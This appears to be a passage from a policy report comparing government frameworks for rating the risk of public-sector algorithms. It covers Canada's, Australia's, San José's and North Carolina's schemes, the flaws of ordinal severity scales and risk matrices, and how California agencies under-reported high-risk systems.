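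The formula's simplicity might also have caused trouble. "Strictly rule-based logic", such as software that calculates taxes owed, is on the list of systems that may not need a review. A pretrial formula that adds points for past convictions is arguably rule-based too, yet bail decisions are on the list of signs of high risk. An officer should follow the second list, because even a simple formula can affect whether a defendant goes free.

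The GovAI Coalition's templates are not binding on their own, but the coalition invites governments to borrow, edit and adopt them. San José has gone further with its own policy. According to the summary in AGORA's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12*, the policy was enacted in June 2024, requires an AI review and allows discipline for staff who break the rules. It also bans real-time biometric identification, emotion analysis and social scoring. In effect, the bans create a fourth tier for uses that no safeguard makes acceptable. This tier includes real-time face recognition, for which the coalition's handbook would require a full review.

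### North Carolina: scoring the paperwork

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology publishes a rubric whose points do not measure harm. Reviewers score sections of an assessment from 0 to 10, and a *higher* total means lower risk. They rate a system with a total of 20 or less as high risk and do not approve it. A total from 21 to 35 means moderate risk.

Three of the sections cover the system's purpose and data, its testing, and its mitigation and monitoring. A proposal with no performance measures and no plan to protect data gets 0 to 3 for mitigation, while one with continuous monitoring and a clear strategy gets 7 to 10. These scores mostly reflect how well the agency has prepared.

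If an agency has excellent documents, its proposed tool for deciding who loses disability benefits could earn 30 points from those three sections alone, enough to keep it out of the high-risk range. A program that counts park visitors, proposed without any documents, would earn at most 9 points from the same sections. Even with a perfect 10 in the remaining section, its total of 19 would make it high risk.

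The rubric is a reasonable test of whether a proposal is ready. Nobody should launch a system without knowing its purpose or how to monitor it, and an agency can fix a low score by doing the missing work. But the rubric can rank systems in the wrong order of risk, so a city that copied it would need a separate question about harm to decide how much preparation is enough.

The coalition's handbook also has a zero-to-five points scale, but it is for judging vendors' answers when they compete for a contract. A vendor can win by giving good answers about a product that is still high-risk.

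### The designs side by side

These systems could give very different results for Allegheny County's screening tool. Suppose the tool scored 113 of Canada's 169 points, or 67 percent, mostly for impact and data. That would put it at Level III, and the deduction would lower the score to 57 percent without changing the level. A person would have to make the final decision, as the county's screeners already do, and the head of the department would have to approve the tool. Under Australia's table, the tool's use of treatment records could count as a severe privacy consequence. An officer using the coalition's handbook would find traits of medium risk, because staff make the decisions, and of high risk, because families can't opt out, and would choose high. The tool might do well in North Carolina, because the rubric rewards the kind of documents the county has published.

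For a city with few staff, San José's approach of starting with a quick screening is the most practical, because it leaves more time for the systems that need it. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on one officer's judgment to choose the tier and decide what a high-risk system must do. Adding Canada's fixed duties would help. A department head who knows that a high rating requires a human decision and a named approver can budget for both, and has less room to negotiate out of them.

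| Framework | Inputs | How ratings combine | Tiers | Do mitigations lower the tier? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco toolkit (2018) | Answers on impact, data use, accountability, historic bias and technical bias | Separate ratings, with no single total | Levels within each category; no overall tier | No; staff choose them after rating, and may then rate again | Voluntary |
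| Canada | 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions | Weighted sum as a percentage of the maximum | Four | Yes, by 15 percent of the raw score if mitigation reaches 80 percent; carrying out the required duties does not | Mandatory for federal departments under a Treasury Board directive |
| Australia | Consequence and likelihood for eight risks | Each pair gives a rating for that risk | Five consequence levels | Not in principle, though some descriptions assume a quick response | Government policy, with mandatory actions for uses within its scope |
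| San José and the GovAI Coalition | Ability to opt out, severity of harm, and lists of typical traits | An officer's judgment; the higher tier if unsure | Three, plus uses that San José bans | Partly; human oversight and notice are traits of lower tiers | City policy in San José; voluntary templates elsewhere |
| North Carolina | Quality of documents, testing and monitoring | Sum of section scores; a higher total means lower risk | High, moderate and lower risk | Yes, directly | State rubric that determines approval |

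## Why are severity scales hard to calibrate?

Canada's points, Australia's table of harms and San José's lists of traits all depend on someone deciding what words like "moderate" and "high" mean. Calibration means setting those levels so that the same rating represents a similar amount of risk for any system and any assessor. Bannister and Connolly (2020), in *Administration by algorithm*, argue that governments need calibration because the risks of their algorithms range from "the insignificant to the momentous."

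People who write severity scales seldom explain how they chose the levels. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Only 36 of them distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions.

### Levels have an order but no distances

A severity scale is an ordinal scale, which means that its levels have an order but no known distances between them. High is worse than medium and medium is worse than low, but the scale doesn't show how much worse. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the problem with a classification by S. S. Stevens, a psychologist who sorted scales by the arithmetic they allow:

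- **Nominal**, such as kinds of fruit: only "same" or "different"
- **Ordinal**, such as school grades: ranking as well
- **Interval**, such as temperature in Celsius: adding and subtracting as well
- **Ratio**, such as weight: multiplying and dividing as well

Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 does not establish how much worse one level is than another. Suppose a city rates two systems in five categories. System A gets 3 in one category and 1 in the other four, for an average of 1.4. System B gets 2 in every category, for an average of 2.0, so B looks riskier. If the city relabels the top level 10 instead of 3, A's average rises to 2.8 while B's stays at 2.0, and A looks riskier even though neither the systems nor the order of the levels has changed.

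The two results differ because they are based on different distances between the ratings. A is one step worse than B in one category (high instead of medium) and one step better in the other four (low instead of medium). With the labels 1, 2 and 3, every step counts the same, so four steps outweigh one. The ranking flips when the top label passes 6, because the step from medium to high then counts for more than four steps from low to medium. If low means a lost afternoon, medium a lost week's wages and high a month in jail, a factor of four between the two steps seems much too small. A team that averages its ratings makes a judgment about the size of these steps without noticing.

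Multiplying levels is no sounder than adding them. Krisper points out that the choice between adding and multiplying likelihood and severity is only a convention, and it can change the ranking. Adding ranks a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 above one with likelihood 2 and severity 3, by 6 to 5, while multiplying reverses the order. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, found the same kind of arithmetic in guidance from Britain's aviation regulator. Its scores make a "remote" but "hazardous" event exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one.

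### Choosing a rule for combining ratings

A city that wants one tier from several ratings needs an aggregation rule. Three common rules give different results for systems A and B:

| Rule | System A | System B | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 3 | 2 | One exaggerated rating sets the tier |
| Average | 1.4 | 2.0 | Several harmless categories hide a grave one |
| Weighted sum, with 60 percent on the first category | 2.2 | 2.0 | Debatable weights look like a measurement |

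The highest-rating rule uses only the order of the levels, so relabeling them can't change which system comes first. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) uses this rule to grade AI models' answers to patients because it treats severity as "ordinal, not additive." The rule gives a system with one high rating the same result as a system with five, so Doshi also reports how many categories of risk each answer contains.

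The rule assumes that "high" for privacy is about as bad as "high" for impact. Each added category also gives assessors another chance to overrate a system. If they wrongly rate a harmless category high 10 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless system with five categories has a 41 percent chance of being placed in the top tier. Staff who see this often may become reluctant to rate anything high.

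Averaging tends to err in the other direction. A department could improve its score by adding categories in which its system rates low. If the city adds five such categories for system A, the system's average falls from 1.4 to 1.2, though its one serious problem is as bad as before.

With a weighted sum, the city can give impact more weight than the other categories. But on a scale of 1 to 3, a system that scores 3 on impact and 1 on everything else outranks a system with the reverse scores only if impact carries more than half the total weight. Canada's questionnaire gives its impact and decision areas together much less than half.

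Of the three rules for setting a tier, using the highest rating is the safest because when it errs, it usually leads to too much scrutiny. A weighted sum is defensible if the city publishes its weights and checks that one grave harm can still put an algorithm in the top tier, but a plain average is hard to justify.

### What can go wrong in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

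Severity scales are hard to calibrate partly because of what Cox calls range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. In a two-by-two matrix, for example, likelihood and severity might both run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A risk is low if both numbers are below the cut, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A risk with likelihood 0.01 and severity 0.51 has an expected loss of about 0.005. One with likelihood 0.49 and severity 0.99 has an expected loss of about 0.485, roughly 95 times as much, but both are rated medium.

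The top level of a scale can cover an even wider range. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a petroleum journal's summary of work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes a matrix in which "catastrophic" covers every loss above $20 million. A $50 billion accident would get the same rating as a $21 million one.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. On the same two-by-two matrix:

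- Likelihood 0.37 and severity 0.38 rates **low**, with an expected loss of 0.14.
- Likelihood 0.10 and severity 0.65 rates **medium**, with an expected loss of 0.065.

The risk with the lower rating is more than twice as large. In both cases, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains that Cox studied risks with a similar pattern, where likelihood falls as severity rises. If every risk adds up to 0.75, risks rated low all have expected losses between 0.125 and 0.141, while those rated medium all have expected losses below 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk backwards, which is worse than choosing at random, and Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such cases.

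The reversal also depends on where the cutoffs between ratings are. If likelihood and severity added up to 1.2 instead, every risk would be rated medium or high, and the high ones would be larger. But likelihood and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because agencies work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. In a city, small billing errors probably happen every week and wrongful evictions much less often.

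Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, where severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was severe, with the largest risk in the low category 1,000 times the smallest. But every hazard rated medium was larger than every hazard rated low. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the theory was right but that the practical problem was limited for these data.

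Krisper repeats another of Cox's examples, which is closer to how software causes harm. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the small spills as medium risk, because each is negligible, and the large spill as high risk, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A billing algorithm that overcharges every household by a few cents could escape notice in the same way.

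### Designing a consistent matrix

Cox also worked out how to build a matrix that avoids the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, goes through the proof. It rests on three conditions:

1. Every risk rated high must be larger than every risk rated low.
2. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from low to high.
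3. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the extremes.

Only one pattern on a three-by-three matrix with three ratings meets all of these conditions. In it, the bottom row and left column are low, the top right cell is high, and the three remaining cells are medium. A harm in the lowest likelihood row is therefore always rated low, even someone's death.

Few city governments would accept that result, which follows because the bottom row includes likelihoods close to zero, where even a terrible harm has almost no expected loss. To avoid it, a city could set a minimum likelihood for the row, such as 1 in 10,000, and make each severity level many times worse than the one below it. It could also decide that expected loss is the wrong measure for grave harms, but then it would need another rule for how much extra caution to take.

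### Small harms to many and grave harms to few

Cox's examples start with numerical severities, which a city rarely has. If a city measured severity by total time lost, a permit system that delays 50,000 residents by 10 minutes each (about 8,300 hours) would rank as more severe than a pretrial formula that wrongly keeps five people in jail for 30 days each (3,600 hours).

Rating only the harm to the worst-off person avoids this result but ignores how many people are harmed, so wrongly jailing 500 people would rate the same as wrongly jailing one. The criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service include in the top level both a death and anything that "impacts on a large number of patients." If that wording is taken literally, a late appointment letter to 10,000 people would rank with a death. A better method is to rate the harm to one person, record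 separately how many people it could affect, and let a large number raise the level by no more than one step.

Totals can also hide who bears the harm. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues describe assessing algorithms for clients by multiplying the magnitude of each harm by its likelihood, then doing the same for the closest alternative without AI. Even if the algorithm causes less harm overall, they treat the harm as significant if it falls more heavily on one group than before. For example, a new screening tool might cut a city's wrongful investigations from 400 a year to 300 but double them in one neighborhood, from 100 to 200.

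### Harms with no common unit

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) sets numerical thresholds for five levels of impact. It rates a cost to a citizen as negligible below £1,000 and catastrophic above £100,000. It rates a delay in getting access to a service as negligible under an hour and catastrophic over 24 hours.

Each set of figures is sensible by itself, but the same level can mean very different harm on different scales. Wrongly docking £900 from someone's benefits is negligible on the cost scale, while a library booking page being down for two days is catastrophic on the delay scale. Privacy, equity and fairness, which involve some of the most disputed harms, have no figures because they are on a list of impacts that can't be quantified. For these, CDDO advises teams to consult stakeholders and experts and assign a sensible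 score.

Severity scales are hard to calibrate even for experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level scale that covered ten areas of harm. The top level was for more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treating those thresholds as equal implies that a death is as bad as losing $100,000, which probably nobody intended. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, but they needed a common scale to compare such different harms.

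A city can sometimes compare two systems without converting their ratings to a common scale. If one system rates at least as high as another in every category, and higher in at least one, it is riskier whatever the weights. Systems A and B can't be ranked this way because each rates higher than the other in some category. San Francisco's toolkit keeps the ratings separate and doesn't rank such systems, but a manager with only one auditor still has to choose which to audit. The manager should write down the reason for that choice, because a formula would hide it.

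### Overlapping categories

One fact can raise several ratings. If a city trains a tool on arrest records from heavily patrolled neighborhoods, assessors may rate it high for data use, historic bias and technical bias. If each rating rises from 1 to 3, their sum grows by 6 points, as much as it would for three unrelated problems. Krisper notes that if two scales always give the same value, the second adds no information. Using only the highest rating avoids counting the same problem more than once, as sums and averages do.

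Still, ratings that rise together sometimes reflect different harms. For example, Allegheny County's use of drug treatment records raises concerns about both privacy and bias. A team can check whether two concerns are separate by asking whether fixing one would leave the other in place. Getting patients' consent would address the privacy concern but would not make the predictions any fairer, so the team should keep both ratings.

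### Missing and ambiguous likelihoods

A new algorithm has no record of errors, and an established one may record only some of them. Bannister and Connolly give the example of hiring software. An employer who hires a poor candidate on its advice will probably find out, but one who rejects an excellent candidate never will. Likewise, if a benefits tool wrongly turns people away and they don't appeal, those errors go unrecorded.

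Assessors can know a tool's error rate and still reach opposite likelihood ratings. CDDO's likelihood scale runs from "rare" (below 5 percent) to "almost certain" (above 80 percent). Suppose a tool makes 20,000 decisions a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious error. An error in any one decision is rare, but the city should expect about 20 errors a year, so it is almost certain that someone will be harmed. CDDO's method multiplies likelihood by impact, both on a scale of 1 to 5, so a tool with the top impact level could score either 5 or 25. Assessors need to know whether to rate the chance of error per decision, per person or per year.

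### Cliffs at the thresholds

On CDDO's scale, an increase in likelihood from 19 to 21 percent moves a risk from likelihood level 2 to level 3. At the top impact level, this raises the score from 10 to 15, although few teams could estimate a likelihood to within 2 percentage points. Under Canada's rules, a small change in the score near a threshold can remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

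Large differences in duties also give people a reason to argue about borderline scores. In the car industry, according to Krisper, lowering one such score can move a component from the strictest safety class to the second strictest and halve the development effort.

The position of the cut-offs matters too. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the ranges in a matrix and found that a small change could greatly reorder the risks. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The researchers warn that slightly different descriptions of the levels could move some risks across the 10 percent threshold.

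A tiered framework needs cut-offs because each duty either applies or doesn't. But a city can limit the effect of a borderline mistake by introducing duties gradually. If public notice starts at one level, outside review at the next and senior approval at the one above, a system rated one level too low misses one safeguard instead of all three.

### Are coarse scales good enough for discussion?

Defenders of coarse scales say the scales are mainly meant to help people discuss risks and set priorities. Vatanpour and colleagues criticize risk matrices but think that building one can start a valuable discussion among staff about what could go wrong. The creators of San Francisco's toolkit also hoped to start conversations. A coarse scale at least reflects how little a team knows, since nobody can measure the risk of historic bias precisely.

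The defense is strongest for very different systems. Cox's figure of less than 10 percent applies to randomly selected pairs, but a park counter and a pretrial formula are so far apart that almost any scale will separate them. Coarse scales are much less reliable for the many systems in between, and people make this worse by favoring a few of the levels. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75 percent of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, which leaves little more than two working levels.

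In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK to test whether matrices help people understand risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.60 out of 18 questions about comparing flood risks. People who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.21, and the difference was not statistically significant.

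The second experiment also compared two ways of labeling the levels, where each level was five times the one before. People who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered 10.39 questions correctly on average, compared with 7.61 for people who saw 1 to 5. The 1-to-625 labels helped both people who read plain text and people who used a matrix, so people seem to benefit from seeing the distances between levels. The matrices did beat text in this experiment on a broader score that included easier questions.

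The participants were members of the public who worked alone on invented risks. A team discussing its own algorithm might benefit more from a matrix, or its members might defer to their manager. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management decisions and found none.

On this evidence, a coarse scale is a reasonable way to organize a meeting. But a tiered framework uses the rating for more than discussion, since the level can determine whether a family gets a human decision or an outside review. Vatanpour and colleagues warn that a matrix should only inform a decision, not determine it. A city that attaches duties to its levels needs to put more work into the scale.

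### Anchors and reference cases

An anchor describes what belongs at a given severity level. The table gives this report's own anchors for harm to one person, each with a reference case that assessors can compare with a new system.

| Level | Worst realistic harm to one person | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Loses up to a day; staff can fully reverse the error | A tool that sorts tax files |
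| Medium | Loses money or a service, but keeps a home, a livelihood and good health | A teacher evaluation that affects a raise |
| High | Loses liberty, a home, a livelihood or custody of a child, or suffers serious injury | A pretrial risk formula |

Anchors seem to work best when they describe something an assessor can observe. Doshi had three AI models grade the same medical answers and measured their agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 in four categories where the graders could look for specific wording, such as a dose, but 0.19 and 0.31 in two categories that required clinical judgment. Human assessors might behave differently, but the result is a reason to write "loses a home" instead of "suffers significant harm".

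People can interpret the same words very differently even after someone explains them, according to research that Eight to Late cites, so written guidance has limits. Reference cases help because an assessor can ask whether a new tool is more like the teacher evaluation or the pretrial formula. Before using a scale, a city could have several departments rate the same dozen cases separately and rewrite any level on which they disagree. Assessors will still disagree after that, but the city will know where to expect it.

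If a city is willing to state how much worse each level is, it can also change the labels. Calling the levels 1, 5 and 25 would make the value judgment visible, so the council could debate it.

### Override triggers

An override trigger is a fact that sets a minimum tier regardless of the other answers. For example, a city could put any algorithm that influences jail, eviction or child custody in the top tier. The trigger would keep a low average from hiding a severe harm, and it would work even if nobody could estimate how likely the harm was.

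Departments will argue about the triggers' wording. A program that schedules eviction hearings arguably "influences" evictions, since a tenant with less time to find a lawyer could be more likely to lose. A short list of triggers with examples is easier to enforce than a long one. If half the city's systems set off a trigger, the top tier no longer helps anyone set priorities.

### Stating uncertainty

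A single rating can't show that a team is unsure, or that the same error could have mild or terrible results. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes handling this in weather forecasting by having the forecaster give a separate likelihood for each level of severity, such as more than 100, 150 or 200 millimeters of rain in a day. The weather service would then issue the highest warning that any pair of severity and likelihood produces.

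The levels overlap on purpose, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. If the minimum for a warning was 10 percent and the levels did not overlap, a forecast with a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would lead to no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27 percent. But a forecast with an 11 percent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would lead to one.

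A team assessing a benefits tool could do the same by estimating the chance that a wrongly suspended family loses at least a week's payment, at least a month's, or its home. If the team has too little information for percentages, it can give a range such as "medium to high". The city should then apply the duties for the higher level until the department collects better data.

### Checking ratings against incidents

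Taggart and Wilke also describe a method for scoring forecasts against the weather that follows. It is designed so that forecasters score best on average when they report the likelihoods they actually believe. A city could score its assessors the same way on outcomes it can count, such as wrongly suspended benefits.

Some researchers use public records of AI failures instead. *CORTEX* (2025) bases its likelihood scores on the AI Incident Database and gives the top score to the quarter of risks with the most frequent incidents. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also draws on recorded incidents but uses only the order of the severity levels, which avoids treating them as amounts.

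Such records are a weak basis for estimating likelihood. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied 480 incidents from the same database and found that outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95 percent of them. The paper describes its sample as publicly visible failures, not a complete count. The database also doesn't show how often each kind of system worked properly. A difference between thirty reports about face recognition and two about benefits software might only reflect what journalists investigate. The incidents are more useful as reference cases and for identifying harms a team has overlooked.

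A city's own records are better for checking levels, because they let the city compare errors with total decisions. If 4 of 40 tools rated low have caused someone to lose a home or a job within two years, the anchors are unclear or assessors are ignoring them. High ratings are harder to check, because if 10 tools rated high cause no serious harm, the ratings may have been too high or the safeguards may have worked. The city can tell which only by counting the errors that staff caught in time as well as those that reached residents.

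## How do risk ratings turn out when agencies assess themselves?

In most tiered frameworks, the person who rates an algorithm's risk works for the agency that wants to use it. That person has a reason to choose a lower rating, because a high one delays the project and brings reviews, paperwork and sometimes bad publicity. Even a clear scale does little good under those conditions, and the ratings can be badly wrong. California's state government reported in January 2025 that its agencies used no high-risk automated systems, but in June 2026 it reported six.

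### What California counts as high risk

Assembly Bill 302, which the governor signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year until 2029 on the high-risk systems that state agencies use, buy or propose. California Government Code *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) defines high-risk systems in two steps.

First, the system must be an "automated decision system". That means a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that gives a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. The output must help officials make a discretionary decision or replace their judgment, and it must materially affect people. Spam filters, calculators and databases do not count.

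Second, the decisions must have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples are decisions that affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

This severity scale has only two levels. After a high rating, the agency only has to describe the system, its alternatives, the data it uses, any research on how well it works, and any safeguards. The rating does not lead to an audit or an approval process. Agencies should therefore feel less pressure to avoid a high rating than in Canada, where a high rating can require a human decision and a senior official's approval. The law does not apply to San Francisco's algorithms because it excludes local governments, as well as the courts, the Legislature and the University of California.

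### From zero systems to six

For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology sent the definition to 204 agencies. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records that 198 answered and none reported a high-risk system. Those that answered included the corrections department and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits.

The corrections and employment departments both had well-known systems that seemed to qualify, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. The corrections department gave most people in prison a score for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools was COMPAS, the product that ProPublica had studied in Florida. The employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters in 2020 and then paused benefits for 1.1 million people between Christmas and New Year's. The state later confirmed that about 600,000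 of those claims were legitimate. The department would not tell reporters whether it still used the scores, saying its fraud detection methods were confidential.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said it was up to each agency to interpret the law. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, asked for the data behind the report and write in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026) that they received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" for each agency.

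The second inventory was quite different. California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) covers 182 agencies, four of which reported high-risk systems. Six were in use:

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores people's needs to help choose rehabilitation programs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release |
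| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

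The cannabis regulator was also developing a tool to check whether packaging appeals to children, and one university campus had tried and dropped a chatbot that screened job applications.

Several of the six are clear cases. The Static Risk Assessment, for example, scores people from 1 to 5. A person who scores 5 can't join the state's community reentry programs and faces the "High Control" level of parole supervision. The corrections department can't change an automated score. Someone who disputes a score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

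Khari Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that, according to the official explanation, the Department of Technology examined agencies' responses more thoroughly the second time and met with agencies to question them. This can be only part of the answer, because the department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can confirm or remove an entry, but they don't reach agencies that answered "no". The corrections and employment departments must therefore have decided to report something before their interviews, and the inventory doesn't include a reason for the change. The news coverage may have influenced them.

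In the follow-up, six agencies withdrew seven systems from the list, and the Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal. Most of the withdrawals look sound, including those of two transportation research tools, a cybersecurity program, and a security system whose automated features were switched off.

But checking only the high ratings can't catch high-risk systems that agencies rated too low. Suppose a state's agencies have 20 high-risk systems and report 10 of them as high risk, along with 5 harmless ones. A reviewer who examines the 15 reported systems can remove the 5 harmless ones, but the list will still omit half of the high-risk systems.

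### Why was the first answer zero?

One possible explanation is that the law defines "high-risk" narrowly. This explanation is strongest for the employment department, because unemployment benefits are not among the law's six examples, and in 2026 the department had to write in its own category. Still, the word "including" before the examples shows that the list is not complete, and losing a benefit at Christmas is a significant effect on any ordinary reading. The explanation is much weaker for the corrections department, because the law mentions both scores and criminal justice. It also can't account for the change, because agencies used the same definition both times.

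Another explanation is that agencies did not know what they were using. The Department of Technology plainly did not. California State University plausibly did not either, since two campuses did not answer the first survey and exam software may seem like a matter for individual instructors. The corrections department as a whole probably did know, because state regulations require it to use COMPAS and the Static Risk Assessment. But most of the officials who answered the survey were chief information officers, who might know that the software exists without knowing what a parole agent does with a score.

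Agencies also had an incentive to rate their systems as low risk. An agency that answered "yes" had to describe the system in detail for the Legislature, while "no" was a complete answer. Nobody checked the "no" answers, and wrong ones carried no penalty. Stricter rules also seemed possible. A separate bill would have required agencies to assess the risks of algorithms behind "consequential" decisions, which legislative staff estimated would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An official who expected such a bill to pass had a reason not to report a system.

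The evidence that incentives influenced the answers is circumstantial, because nobody has shown that an official deliberately gave a wrong one. A busy official who skimmed the form and typed "no" would have produced the same spreadsheet. The causes probably differed by agency, with vague wording mattering most for unemployment benefits and ignorance for the universities. The corrections department's answer is the hardest to excuse, and carelessness or reluctance explains it better than the law's wording does.

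The second inventory is probably still incomplete. Copeland and Glaberson say it omits both an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and a model that predicts the "risk" of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for people with low incomes. Agencies still decide for themselves what to report, much as departments do for San Francisco's inventory.

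### How cities sort their purchases

Most cities buy their AI, so they often rate its risk during the purchase. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They grouped the responses into themes and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and risk assessment forms where these were available. They found participants through professional contacts. Most participants worked in technology roles, and the sample leans toward large cities. The study is good evidence of how these reviews work, but it can't reliably show how common each practice is.

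Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the usual purchasing steps. An employee who wants a product files a request, and technology staff assess it. Some staff use the assessment to sort products into high and low risk. One city requires further assessment, extra reporting, rules for use and regular monitoring for a high-risk product. Approval is much faster for a low-risk product. "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" one employee said. Another explained that with so few staff, the city had to decide which systems deserved a thorough review.

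Having a reviewer assign the rating is better than California's method because the reviewer is not the person who wants the product. But the reviewer starts from the buyer's description, and the buyer knows which description will get next-day approval. A low rating also saves the reviewer time. A department that wants software to rank families for housing aid could call it a "workflow tool", and an overworked reviewer might not ask what it ranks.

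In many of the cities, a risk assessment had no immediate consequence, and staff were only encouraged to deal with the problems they found. That gives people less reason to distort their answers, but also less reason to act on them. Attaching duties to the ratings makes them more useful but gives people a stronger motive to distort them, so a city that does this needs to check its ratings more carefully.

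### What reviewers can't find out

Even an impartial reviewer depends on the vendor for facts. Participants described vendors that refused to share training data or fill in the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, often because they considered the information their intellectual property. Some would not say whether they would train their own models on the city's data, and others would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group.

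Each refusal leaves a gap in a rating like those in San Francisco's toolkit. An assessor can only guess at historic bias without the training data, and a tool that works badly for one group may look fine on average if there are no accuracy figures for each group. Under the coalition's handbook, a refusal would count against the product, but some of these cities went ahead with the purchase anyway.

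Answers can also be hard to use. An employee whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer said her city asks vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for. Her department did not know what value would be good enough. In another city, a team buying a chatbot never discussed the possibility of wrong answers with the vendor.

### Purchases that nobody rates

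Many AI products never reach a reviewer. Cities commonly let employees buy things below a certain price on a city payment card, without competitive bidding or a negotiated contract. A procurement director said these limits were meant to "triage risk" by dollar value. That makes some sense for furniture, where the main danger is wasting money, but it works badly for free tools that can seriously affect people's lives, such as San Francisco's pretrial formula and the predictive policing software that Palantir gave New Orleans.

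Cities also acquire AI by joining another government's contract, or when a vendor adds AI features to software they already have. Employees in several cities said they had struggled to turn such features off. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal competition. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish what share does, but cities do acquire AI in these ways, and a risk rating that applies only to formal purchases will miss it.

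As a result, city staff don't always know what AI their city uses, a problem that may also have affected California's first inventory. One employee said that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had. In another city, technology staff learned that an employee was using a free transcription tool that could pass residents' information to the vendor.

This problem is easier to fix than the vendors' secrecy. One city sends anything that involves a company, even a donation, through a central review. Another added its AI review to its existing online purchasing system, so staff there are fairly confident of catching new products.

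### Who can act on a high rating?

An honest high-risk rating changes little if the reviewer can't stop the purchase. One technology director in the study rejected a product because the vendor said that basic performance information was proprietary. She had the authority to refuse because a city council policy made the AI review mandatory. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and the cities still bought products that fell short of their own standards.

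Ethics toolkits seldom prepare staff to assess their own agencies. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* drew on a 2021 search that found 57 toolkits. It examined 27 of them, including San Francisco's, chosen to vary in origin, audience and format. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. The study was a close reading of the documents and did not observe anyone using them, so it can't show how people respond to what the toolkits require.

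Most of the 27 toolkits rely on technical staff to do the work, some through private reflection and others through team discussion. San Francisco's lists a wider audience than most, including government leaders and vendors' representatives, but it also depends heavily on conversation.

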